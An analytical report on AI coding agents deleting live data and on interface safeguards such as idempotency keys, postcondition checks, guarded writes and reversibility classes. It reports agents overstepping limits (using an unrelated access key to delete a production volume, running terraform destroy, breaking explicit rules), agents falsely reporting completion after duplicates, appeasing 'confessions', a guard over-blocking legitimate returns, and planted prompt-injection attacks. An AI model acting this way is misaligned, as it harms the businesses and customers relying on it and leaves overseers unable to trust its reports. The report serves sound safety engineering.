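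The state file was still on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began to create everything a second time. Grigorev noticed, stopped it, and told Claude to find and delete only the duplicates. Grigorev also copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that Claude could compare it with the new one. Claude unpacked the folder, which replaced the current state file with the old one. When Claude had trouble deleting the duplicates individually, it wrote that `terraform destroy` would be cleaner, and ran that. The command deletes everything listed in the state file, which now included the live platform.

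The call removed the servers, the network, and a database with two and a half years of homework and projects. The automatic backups disappeared too. The database had no deletion protection, and the command ran with an option that skips Terraform's request for confirmation. Grigorev had seen Claude's message before the command ran and thought its reasoning was sound. AWS staff found a backup that Grigorev couldn't see and restored the data after about 24 hours.

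Fortune (2026) gives the root cause as a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the deletion happened because the old state file was brought over from the old computer. Without that file, the same command would probably have removed only the duplicates.

### A domain-name key at PocketOS

PocketOS sells booking software to car rental companies. Its founder, Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the day after the deletion, when nobody yet knew whether the data would be recovered.

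On April 24, 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the system. It tried to fix a login mismatch by deleting a volume, a storage disk at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. The agent found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume, which held the live database, with a single `volumeDelete` request. The next morning, car rental companies that used PocketOS had no record of the customers arriving to collect their cars.

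Crane had created the key to manage domain names, and writes that Railway gave no warning that the key could also delete volumes. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account for Railway, agrees with Crane about the call and the main missing safeguard: customers who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to change their minds, but a deletion requested through the API took effect immediately.

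Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the key. Crane writes that every Railway key has full powers. Abdelwahab writes that Railway also offers keys limited to a single project, but this one covered the whole account, and the setup process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". They also disagree about the backups. Crane writes that Railway kept them on the deleted volume, so PocketOS had to use a three-month-old copy and rebuild recent bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab writes that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the customer now has all its data back. Crane's post does not mention this recovery, but Railway confirmed it to Live Science (*'I violated every principle I was given'*).

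When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. This reply, which Crane presents as a confession, is weak evidence of the cause. Live Science explains that a model writes such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation, and may write what will appease the user. The agent's explanation is plausible, but it might well have written a similar apology for a different error. Replit's agent was wrong even about whether a rollback would work. The request, the key and the contents of the volume are better evidence, since Railway could check them in its records.

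The apology usefully quotes a safety rule that forbids destructive git commands, such as overwriting a shared code history, unless the user asks for them. A request to Railway isn't a git command, so the agent could have followed that rule and still deleted the database.

### 614 links to live files

The September 2026 case involved no cloud service, and the only evidence for it is a Reddit post, no longer online, by a developer whom the agent called Craig. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, gives the most detailed figures and notes that nobody has independently confirmed the loss.

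Craig had given Claude Code 11 repair jobs on a program that analyzes stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the instructions were to work on copies and leave the live files alone, and the first ten jobs went well. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", a test copy of the project. An existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so Claude wrote one to delete the old copy first.

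The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted files there too. In 103 seconds it deleted 55,550 files, 7,332 from the mirror and 48,218 from the live project. It was deleting about 540 files a second, so Craig had little chance to step in. Claude's message, "Craig, stop and read this. I broke something", arrived after the script had finished.

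The project used Git, which stores earlier versions of files, but the script also damaged the folder that held this history. Git could still list thousands of file names, but no longer had their contents. Craig had no current copy elsewhere, and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the history as unrecoverable. Claude Code has a sandbox that limits which files a command can touch, but Antipov points out that it doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, an add-on that runs Linux.

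In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted a year of constitutional law notes and the entire current syllabus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. The agent must have had permission to delete files, which renumbering pages shouldn't require. Baude recovered everything through Dropbox and published the story as a warning.

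### Broad access and written rules

| | What the agent could change | What it had been told | Backups | Test and live systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | The live database | Change nothing without permission | Rollback worked | Not separate |
| DataTalks.Club | The whole course platform | Delete only the duplicates | Deleted, except one that AWS found | Duplicates and live platform in one setup |
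| PocketOS | Everything in the Railway account | Run no destructive git commands unless asked | Seemed lost, but Railway recovered the data | A test job deleted a live volume |
| 48,000 files | The live project as well as the copy | Leave the live files alone | Git history damaged, no current copy elsewhere | The test copy linked to live files |
| Baude's notes | The course files | Renumber pages | Dropbox had copies | No test copy reported |

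In each case the agent could change much more than its job required. A key limited to domain names would have blocked the PocketOS call, just as a separate login restricts what the shop's SQL tool can do.

The instructions failed for different reasons. Replit's agent broke a rule that covered its action. At DataTalks.Club and in Craig's project, the agent seems to have been trying to delete only what it was supposed to, but it misjudged what the command or script would delete. Stricter wording might have helped at Replit, but it probably wouldn't have helped Grigorev or Craig. Crane calls such prompts "advisory, not enforcing" and argues that the barrier has to be in the key or in the system that carries out the deletion, a view that fits all five cases.

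Recovery depended mostly on whether a copy existed that the agent's call could not destroy. AWS, Railway and Dropbox each had one, but Grigorev and Crane didn't know about theirs at the time of the deletions. Craig's only history was in the folder the script was deleting.

The common features don't show how dangerous each one is, because many developers give agents broad access, never lose a file, and have no reason to write about it. To estimate the risk, we would also need to know how many agents have the same access and do no damage.

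### How often do agents take irreversible actions?

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy used Claude to classify sampled tool calls, giving it each call along with the operator's instructions and the conversation so far. Claude classified 0.8% of the calls as apparently irreversible, 80% as made by an agent with a safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% as involving a person.

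Even a rate of 0.8% adds up over a long run. If each call has a probability *p* of being irreversible, and the calls are independent, the chance of at least one irreversible action in *n* calls is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible action would be 8% in a run of 10 calls and 55% in a run of 100. Real calls aren't independent, because irreversible actions cluster in certain jobs. If all the irreversible actions occurred in one run out of 20, and made up 16% of the calls in those runs, the overall rate would still be 0.8%, but only about 5% of runs with 100 calls would include one.

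An action can do serious harm even if it can be reversed. PocketOS got its data back, but by then the rental companies had spent a Saturday reconstructing bookings by hand. Irreversible actions can also be harmless, as most emails to customers are.

Claude also had to classify each action without all the information needed to tell whether it could be undone. Running `terraform destroy` on a test system may take only ten minutes to reverse, but running it on a live database without backups loses the data permanently. At PocketOS, whether the action could be undone depended on whether the request went through Railway's dashboard or its API. The true share of irreversible actions could therefore be higher or lower than 0.8%.

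The figures for human involvement are probably too high. When Anthropic checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. The share of calls with human involvement fell as the work got harder, from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex ones. The 80% figure for safeguards is uncertain too, since a company may have safeguards that don't appear in the conversation.

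A person can be involved in a call without checking it. Grigorev was at the keyboard and let the command run. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they watch the work and step in when something looks wrong. Stepping in can work during a long coding session, but a script that deletes 48,000 files in under two minutes leaves too little time for it.

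Anthropic also had Claude score the risk of each call from 1, for an action with no consequences if it goes wrong, to 10, for one that could cause substantial harm. The great majority scored low. Deploying bug fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6, and retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4. These scores are rough comparisons of how bad an error would be. They don't measure how often errors happen, so the study can't be used to calculate expected harm.

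### Why 188 cases don't give a rate

Incident lists, by contrast, count damage but not the calls that caused none. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. That count alone doesn't show how often agents cause damage, because the rate would be about one in 5,300 if the cases came from a million agent runs and one in 5.3 million if they came from a billion.

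The same problem affects comparisons between models. Four of the five cases above involve Claude, but Claude Code is very popular with programmers, so this doesn't show that Claude is more likely than other models to delete things.

Counts of these incidents are unreliable because some get much more attention than others. Craig's post drew more than 1,400 replies in five days, helped by Claude's odd apology. *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a thread on Railway's support forum, has no replies. The user, johanstivenrengifo, had asked Railway's built-in agent to look into a connection error, and wrote that it deleted the disk holding about 400 MB of backups from a live database. The user marked the thread as solved, but it's unclear whether the data came back. Abdelwahab writes that this agent submits every destructive operation for the user's review. Either the user approved the deletion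 without noticing or the review failed, but it's unclear from the thread which happened.

Incident lists can also make damage look more common or more severe than it was. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, SC Media UK, InternetUA and Antipov all covered the 48,000 files, but their reports all go back to one Reddit post, so they count as one piece of evidence. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* records an allegation by the investor Nick Davidov that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, deleted 15 years of family photos while tidying a desktop. Davidov later got the photos back with help from Apple. People can also blame the wrong program. One developer reported that Claude Code kept wiping unsaved changes, then traced the fault to a separate tool they had built themselves.

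Cyera too benefits if the problem looks large, because it sells software for controlling AI agents. That doesn't make its cases false, but it's a reason to ask what Cyera counts as damage and how it found the cases.

Companies that see both the calls and the damage could provide better figures. Railway now keeps all deleted volumes for 48 hours, including those deleted through its API, so it could count API deletions and the number that customers undo. It would still have to work out which requests came from agents.

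## What should an agent do when it cannot tell whether a call succeeded?

Suppose the shop's agent refunds order 1182, the payment company sends the $60, and the connection drops before the reply arrives. The harness waits 30 seconds and then gives the model a timeout error. The model would see the same error if the request had never reached the payment company. The agent may therefore pay the customer twice if it sends the refund again, or leave them without a refund if it doesn't.

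Suppose the agent makes 10,000 such payments and 200 of them lose their reply, of which 120 went through and 80 did not. (These figures are invented.) Always retrying would pay 120 customers twice, at a loss of $7,200, while never retrying would leave 80 customers without the $4,800 that the shop owes them. Knowing that a payment with a lost reply has a 60% chance of having gone through helps only a little. Retrying is the cheaper guess only if an unpaid customer costs the shop more than 1.5 times as much as a double payment.

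### Why better reasoning isn't enough

Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, argues that even a very capable model can't guarantee the right next step here, because the information it needs never reaches it. Let *h* and *h*′ be two histories, such as "the payment went through" and "the payment never started". Let view(*h*) be what the tool's interface shows the agent after history *h*, and safe(*h*) the set of next actions that would be safe. In simplified notation, the agent has a problem when

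view(*h*) = view(*h*′) and safe(*h*) ∩ safe(*h*′) = ∅

The agent cannot tell the two histories apart, and no action is safe in both. A better model may predict more accurately which one occurred, but it will still sometimes be wrong.

The interface can solve this problem in two ways. It can reveal the state, so that view(*h*) ≠ view(*h*′), for example by letting the agent look up the refund. Or it can make one action safe in both histories, for example by guaranteeing that a repeated refund request has no further effect. The agent can then retry without knowing whether the first request succeeded.

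The argument also applies mainly to agents that have to finish the job without help. If the agent can pass the case to a colleague, doing so is safe whether or not the call succeeded, although the customer has to wait.

### Four ways a reply can mislead

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe four situations in which a tool's reply doesn't match what happened. The shop examples are invented:

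| Failure | What happens | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout after dispatch | The refund goes through, but the reply never arrives | The agent pays again |
| Delayed visibility | The refund goes through, but the payment list doesn't show it for two minutes | The agent checks the list, finds nothing and pays again |
| Partial success | A request to refund three orders pays two and reports success | The agent tells the third customer that the money is coming |
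| Stale data | A colleague edits the order after the agent has read it | The agent acts on the old version |

Changes often take time to become visible because many services keep several copies of their data and update them one after another. A lookup may reach a copy that doesn't have the change yet.

### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is a unique code that the caller attaches to a request. The payment company stores the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the company returns the stored result instead of paying again. In the shop's example, the agent could safely retry all 200 payments with their original keys. The company would make the 80 payments that hadn't gone through and return the stored results for the other 120.

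The service has to save the key and make the change in a single step, as Munjal advised in a talk at the MCP Dev Summit India. If it paid first and crashed before saving the key, a retry would pay again. Services delete old keys after a time, so a retry after that counts as a new payment.

Idempotency keys are harder to use with agents because a model writes a new call after it sees a timeout, whereas an ordinary program resends the same stored request. tianpan.co's *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself* (2026) points out that the model may reword an argument or add a field. If the harness computes the key from the contents of the request, changing the refund reason from "late delivery" to "delivery was late" produces a new key and a second payment. The harness should therefore create the key before the first attempt and reuse it for every retry.

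Letting the model choose the key can also go wrong. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave OpenAI models a timed-out request, its valid key, a clear statement of what that key guaranteed, and a second, invalid key. When the prompt called the invalid key an "Alternative key string", GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 cases. When the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key", Luna used the valid key in 10 cases, used the invalid one in 11, and left the problem unresolved in 19. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra always chose correctly. The "recovery" label was misleading, and Liu and colleagues don't estimate how often a stray key would appear in practice.

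*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) is the biggest test of keys, covering 25,930 runs of nine models on six simulated services, including billing and email. At first, only two of the 11 operations that could create duplicates accepted a key. When all 11 did, the agents attached one in 98% of the runs with a fault, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a slow request caused a duplicate, but about 38 of the 56 retries whose first attempt had no key did. Only two retries used a new key, and both caused duplicates, so omitting the key on the first attempt caused far more duplicates than changing it later.

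### Checking before retrying

Many services don't accept idempotency keys. For those, the agent or its harness can check a postcondition, a statement that must be true if the call worked, such as "the payment list shows one refund of $60 for order 1182". The check has to cover the record's details as well as its existence, because a partly completed call may leave a record with the amount missing.

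Mansoor and colleagues built a wrapper around the tools that makes this check after an unclear reply. The check returns true, false or unknown, and the wrapper retries only if the answer is false. It also attaches an idempotency key to each attempt. They tested it with Gemini Flash-Lite on two simulated jobs: activating a customer account, which includes sending one welcome message, and recording an invoice. The baseline agent had instructions to retry without checking and to leave out keys. With 25 runs for each combination of job, fault level and method, the experiment had 300 runs:

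| Job | Faults | Success, baseline | Success, wrapper | Runs with duplicates, baseline | Runs with duplicates, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate account | Low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| | Medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| | High | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Record invoice | Low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| | Medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| | High | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

The wrapper reduced duplicates in all six comparisons, but only four of the reductions were statistically significant, not all six as Mansoor and colleagues write. Success rates differed significantly only for account activation with many faults. The duplicates that remained are puzzling, since a service that honored a stable key should have left none. Perhaps the simulated tools ignored some keys, or the model made new calls that received new keys.

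In a separate test on account activation, the baseline succeeded in about 58% of runs, the full wrapper in about 72%, and a version of the wrapper that checked but never retried in about 80%. Most of the gain therefore came from not retrying blindly, and the full wrapper's retries may have lowered its success rate.

The baseline agent was also unusually careless, since capable models often check without being told to. In Li's tests, which defined success as making every required change exactly once, a similar wrapper left Claude Opus 5.5's success rate unchanged at 77%. The weakest of the four models compared improved only from 59% to 62%.

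### What checks cost and what they miss

Mansoor and colleagues don't report how many extra calls or how much extra time their checks needed, but Li's data give a rough idea. When the software under the agent automatically retried every timeout and server error, as many client libraries do by default, the average run took 6.6 tool calls, 10,800 tokens and 0.7 simulated minutes, and the success rate was 50%. When the agents handled errors themselves, mostly by checking or asking a person, the averages rose to 8.7 calls, 15,500 tokens and 1.7 simulated minutes, and the success rate rose to 72%.

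A developer who gives an agent a procedure for timeouts should also check the client library's retry settings. If the library retries a payment by itself, the agent never sees the timeout and can't check whether the first attempt succeeded before the library sends another.

Instructions also affect how often agents duplicate actions. Li's tasks ended with an instruction to perform every action exactly once. Without it, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a check could have resolved, mainly among the weaker models.

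Checking whether an action went through before retrying it works well if the change is already visible. The six strongest models in Li's main test created duplicates in only 0.5% of runs when the action had gone through but the reply was lost. When the first request was still in progress during the check, the same models created duplicates in 56% of runs. The agent looked for the payment, correctly found nothing, and paid again. Then the first payment went through as well.

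Li proves that checking alone can't prevent this. Suppose an agent always completes the job within *T* seconds if the first request never ran. To do so, it must retry within *T* seconds. Now suppose the first request is merely slow and takes effect after *δ* seconds, and that changes take *λ* seconds to become visible. If

*δ* > *T* + *λ*

then everything the agent sees before its retry is the same in both cases. It therefore retries in the second case too, and creates a duplicate.

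Waiting before checking helps if the service has a known limit on how long a request can take. When slow requests always took 90 seconds, a harness that waited 120 seconds before checking achieved 99% success, and the average run took 3.8 minutes instead of 2.9. With a 60-second wait, success was 43%. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a one-hour wait achieved 84%, and the average run took 50 minutes. When every operation accepted a key and the harness attached one, success was 94% and the average run took 1.5 minutes.

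An unreliable way to check whether a call succeeded can be worse than none. In runs with operations that don't accept keys, agents created duplicates 28% to 31% of the time when they had some way to look up the result, but only 13% of the time when they had none, because they then usually asked a person. The comparison is imperfect, since only one service, a social media site, had no lookup. But it suggests that a tool's description should say how long changes take to appear, so that the agent doesn't treat an empty result as proof that the call failed.

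The user may never hear about the error. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

### Guarded writes

A guarded write changes a record only if a stated condition still holds. Suppose the agent reads version 14 of order 1182 and asks the shop's system to mark the order as refunded only if it is still at version 14. If a colleague has since edited the order, the system rejects the change. It also rejects a retry if the first attempt succeeded, because the order is then at version 15. A rejected request leaves the order unchanged, but the agent can't tell from the rejection which of these happened, so it has to read the order again.

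Checking the order's version protects the order record but may not prevent a duplicate charge. The payment company doesn't receive that version, so the payment needs its own idempotency key or another safeguard.

Munjal also recommends tools that set a value over tools that add to it. Repeating `set_quantity(7)` leaves the stock at 7, while repeating a call that adds one makes the count wrong. But if the shop sells two items between attempts, retrying `set_quantity(7)` changes the stock from 5 back to 7 unless a version check blocks it.

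### Resumable calls and MCP's Tasks extension

Some calls take minutes or hours, and many clients and networks close connections before then. A resumable call has an identifier that lets the harness reconnect and request the result without starting the job again.

Developers used to build this themselves by giving the agent one tool to start a job and another to check on it. *SEP-1686*, a proposal for changing MCP (Bansal and Chang, 2025), describes the problems Amazon and its customers had with this approach. One model invented job names. Others checked once, told the user they were waiting, and stopped. Every check also required another pass through the model.

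With the Tasks feature of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the harness checks on the call. Tasks began as an experimental part of the core specification, but production use led to a redesign, and it then became an official extension. The extension works with the MCP version released in July 2026, and both client and server must support it.

When a call will take a long time, the server replies with a task ID instead of a result. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* requires the server to save the task before it sends this reply, so the ID works immediately. The harness stores the ID and checks the task's status at intervals until the task ends. If the harness crashes, it can resume checking with the same ID. *SEP-2663* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026) explains that a status request only reads, so repeating it is harmless.

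Some details could still mislead an agent. The status "completed" includes calls in which the tool returned an error, so the harness also has to read the result. The server may keep working after a request to cancel, so if the agent cancels a slow refund and immediately pays the customer another way, both payments may go through. The server may also delete a task after its stated lifetime, and the harness can then no longer look up what happened.

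The extension doesn't solve the problem of a lost first reply. The server creates the task ID, so if that reply is lost, the harness has no ID to ask about, and the extension has no command for listing tasks. Bansal and Chang had proposed that the client create the ID because, they warned, a client relying on server-created IDs would have "no safe way to retry" after a timeout.

A standard field for idempotency keys would close this gap. MarlzRana (2026) drafted one for MCP's Python software in March, but a reviewer replied that the specification had no such field and that its maintainers had left keys to a later proposal. In September, Li was still calling for a standard key argument. Until MCP has one, the developer of a refund tool can add a key to the tool's own arguments.

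### AFT-Bench

Wang tested several of these methods in AFT-Bench, which measures how a tool's interface affects an agent's behavior. Each comparison uses pairs of runs that differ only in the interface, with the same task, starting data, fault and model. Wang first used a scripted agent to confirm that the faults and measurements worked, then froze the design and ran Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol on six types of task. All three models completed runs on every task type, giving 2,385 rows of results.

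The test software caused each fault at a chosen point, for example by dropping the reply after the service had saved a change. It scored the outcome from the stored data and an event log rather than from the agent's final message. An agent that correctly refused to act, such as when it had lost its permission, counted as successful.

These are the combined results for the three models. Each row is based on 72 pairs, except the last, which has 144:

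| Interface feature | Fault | Effect in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Resumable calls | Interrupted connection | Recovery up 100 (100 to 100) |
| Progress saved outside the running program | Program loses its memory | Recovery up 100 (100 to 100) |
| Idempotency and related guarantees | Reply lost after the change | Duplicates down 56.9 (37.5 to 76.4) |
| Guarded writes and related guarantees | Data or permissions change before the write | Unsafe changes down 50.0 (30.6 to 68.1) |
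| Postcondition checks | Tool reports the wrong outcome | False final reports down 27.8 (18.1 to 37.5) |

Two further comparisons found that tool search saved about 4,000 tokens without making the right tools harder to find.

The experiment's design nearly guaranteed the two 100-point effects. Every agent recovered when the interface let it resume, and none did when Wang removed that feature. This confirms that the features work and that a better model can't replace them, but it doesn't show how much they would help with other kinds of failure.

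The effect on duplicates is more informative, because a careful agent could avoid duplicates even without the guarantees. GPT-5.6 Sol benefited less than the other two models. Wang also repeated the duplicate and unsafe-change tests on a real SQLite database. The weaker interfaces produced nine duplicates and three unsafe changes, and the stronger ones produced none.

Postcondition checks reduced false final reports by 35.4 points for Qwen and 47.9 for DeepSeek, but did not reduce them for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT received the same evidence, but it was already cautious about claiming success and avoided these errors without the checks. The combined reduction of 27.8 points therefore doesn't describe any of the three models well. In a smaller test with 27 pairs, in which the tool completed only part of a job but reported all of it as done, checks improved the accuracy of final reports by 51.9 points.

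A company that uses GPT-5.6 Sol might decide that such checks aren't worth the delay. It should test this on its own tasks first, and again whenever it changes models, because the new one may be less cautious.

None of these figures measure how often such failures happen in production. In the duplicate test, the service always made the change and the reply was always lost. In the invented shop example, that happens to 120 of 10,000 payments, so a 56.9-point reduction would prevent about 68 double payments. If it happened to two payments in 10,000, the same feature would prevent about one. Mansoor and colleagues also chose their own fault rates, including a 35% chance of a timeout at the highest level. The shop could find its actual rate by comparing the timeouts in its logs with the payment company's records.

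## Which actions can be undone?

Idempotency keys and version checks can stop an agent from acting twice or on old data. They don't help when the agent has taken the wrong action, which the shop then has to reverse if it can. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions into four groups. Some actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. Some have an exact inverse, as when an agent creates a file and then deletes it. Others allow only compensation, a later action that offsets the effect without restoring the earlier state, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee. The rest are irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of some data.

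Zhai and colleagues argue that once an agent has acted, a better model can't make the action easier to undo or make up for, because better planning can't recall a sent email. Only different tools can make that easier, such as an email tool that waits ten minutes before sending. A better model can still help by not sending the wrong email.

### Three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. A complete record of that state must exist. The agent must be able to write it back with its own permissions, without anyone's help. And outsiders must not have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

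Suppose the shop's agent wrongly rewrites a paragraph in an internal document, and the harness has saved the old version. All three conditions hold, but a colleague has since corrected another paragraph. Restoring the saved version would remove both the agent's mistake and the colleague's correction. The conditions therefore aren't enough when several people work on the same file. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents TaskVM, an interface for supervising agents that marks such an edit as a conflict and asks the user to resolve it.

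A public message fails the third condition. If the agent posts a customer's address under a review and deletes it a minute later, the page looks as it did before, but some readers may still have the address. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives a similar example, in which reverting a file on a developer's computer doesn't retract a release that users have already installed.

Refunding a mistaken $60 charge compensates for the error without fully undoing it. The customer gets the money back but may have gone without it for several days and paid an overdraft fee. A mistaken refund is harder to reverse, because the shop usually can't take the money back without the customer's agreement.

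Waghmare and Sufi turn these distinctions into five classes. The shop examples are invented:

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Look up an order | Act |
| R1, restorable | Restoring the exact earlier state | Edit a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known action at a limited cost | Book a courier pickup that has a cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
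| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Change who can log in | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Impossible | Publish a customer's address | Never act alone |

### What MCP's hints leave out

The three MCP safety hints described earlier cover different properties, as does a fourth, the open-world hint. Nuri (2025), in *MCP Tool Annotations*, a guide updated in October 2026, lists all four, each either true or false:

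| Hint | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | False |
| Destructive | The tool may delete or overwrite data, as opposed to only adding it | True |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
| Open-world | The tool deals with outside people or systems | True |

Apart from the read-only hint, these hints are little help in judging whether the agent can undo a call. Sending an email only adds something, so a server can reasonably mark the email tool as non-destructive, even though the agent usually can't take the email back. Deleting a file is idempotent, since a second deletion has no further effect, but the file is still gone.

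Because a server can give false hints, MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked during the proposal's review how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, the developers decided to let each client choose how much weight to give the hints, based on what it knows about the server. The documentation for one MCP software kit is stricter, and says clients should never base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers. A shop can skip confirmation for tools that its own servers mark as read-only. With an unknown server, it can safely believe a warning that a tool is destructive, but not an assurance that it is harmless.

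Waghmare and Sufi compared the hints with their own labels for 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. They labeled 333 tools R0, 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4. They translated the hints into these classes for the 481 tools whose hints they could verify. Read-only tools became R0, and all other open-world tools became R4. Among the rest, non-destructive tools became R1 and destructive ones R3.

The two methods gave different classes for 118 of the 481 tools, or 24.5%. The class based on the hints was stricter for 85 and looser for 33. If an agent has to ask permission for R2 and above, the choice of method changes whether it must ask for 61 tools. An agent using the hints would have to ask for 41 tools that need no permission under the labels. It would not have to ask for 20 that do need permission under the labels, including ten marked read-only but labeled irreversible in the study. Some disagreement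 was unavoidable, because no combination of hints translates into R2.

These figures don't show which method is right. The labels are drafts that the researchers prepared with AI, and only Sufi, a coauthor, reviewed them. Sufi rated 148 tools, matching the draft label on 75 and choosing a stricter class for 67 and a looser one for 6. The review was far from independent, because Sufi approved an AI's suggestions in batches for 139 of the ratings, yet Sufi still disagreed with about half the labels. The sample overrepresented the rarer classes, so the match rate for all 536 tools could be quite different.

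Sufi's ratings differed most from the draft labels on exact restoration (R1). The sample included all 31 tools drafted as R1, but Sufi gave that rating to only two tools. The two sets of ratings were based on different assumptions about who might notice a change and who could reverse it. A company that adopts such labels would first have to settle those questions for its own systems.

### When undo destroys later work

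Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether undo procedures work. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, another writer sometimes changed it afterwards, and the researchers tried three ways to remove the agent's edit. All four test files gave the same results:

| Later change | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if nothing has changed | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restored | Restored | Restored |
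| Another paragraph | Later work lost | Left for a person | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| The same line | Later work lost | Left for a person | Left for a person |

Undoing commits (saved sets of changes) in Git caused similar problems. The researchers undid an agent's commit with a command that moves the project back by one commit. This normally worked, but if a colleague had committed after the agent, the command removed the colleague's commit from the current version and left the agent's in place. It also lost Git's record of any unfinished merge, although the study had labeled the commit tool R1.

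In a database test, the agent created a table and somebody later added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's action returned the database to its original state but also erased the new row. A check that only compared the database with its starting state would have passed. For changes to existing rows, the researchers used an undo that ran only if the row still held the agent's value, so it didn't overwrite later changes.

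Even closing a browser tab can't be labeled simply as reversible or irreversible, because the result depends on the browser and the type of text field. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three restored text from a rich-text editor. The researchers chose all these cases to test particular claims, so the results show how undo can fail but not how often.

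### Would the labels have stopped attacks?

Waghmare and Sufi applied several approval rules to records of 2,158 past runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet to see how the labels would work in practice. In 949 of the runs, an attacker had planted instructions in text that the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could link 29 of those to a particular call.

| Rule | Attack calls held, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 ordinary runs |
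|---|---|---|
| Hold only high-severity calls | 9 | 1,087 |
| Hold every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Use the labels and a session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same, but allow some file edits with a saved copy | 29 | 1,903 |

Once the agent has read any data, the session guard treats a call that could send data outside as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. It caught 11 more attacks than holding every write for approval, with only nine more approval requests. It caught all 11 because it counts a web page request as a possible leak, since the address can carry private data to an attacker. When the researchers treated web requests as ordinary reads, the guard caught 18 attacks, the same number as holding every write. The improvement therefore came from the leak rule, and the finer classes added little.

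The labels also didn't reduce the number of approval requests, and fewer requests would be a main reason to use them. Saved copies removed only one request from the ordinary runs. Because the study used recordings, it can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal.

### Looking for an inverse before each call

POLAR, which Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, tested on customer-service tasks, looks for a way to undo a call before it allows it. A person first lists which tools reverse which others, under what conditions and with what losses. When the agent proposes a change, POLAR searches the list for reversing steps and checks their conditions against the current records. Each step gets a score from 0 for irreversible to 1 for an exact inverse, and the weakest step determines the result:

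score of the recovery path = lowest score of any step in it

POLAR blocks the call if it finds no complete path or if the score is below 0.80. In the tests, compensation with a small loss scored 0.855, so POLAR would allow a booking with a low cancellation fee. Adding an email to the same plan would lower the score to zero.

The tests covered six models on airline, retail and telecom tasks, with 150 attempted runs for each combination of model and domain. POLAR raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations. Four of the six models improved on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but five did worse on retail tasks. gpt-oss-120B's retail score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. In retail, POLAR mostly blocked returns and exchanges, which are often what the customer wants.

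The search for an inverse may not explain even the airline gains. Kang and colleagues ran a version of POLAR with almost no inverses on its list, which blocked nearly every change. It raised Qwen3-8B's airline score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. The weaker models may have made so many bad changes that refusing most of them helped. The scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how much harm POLAR prevented.

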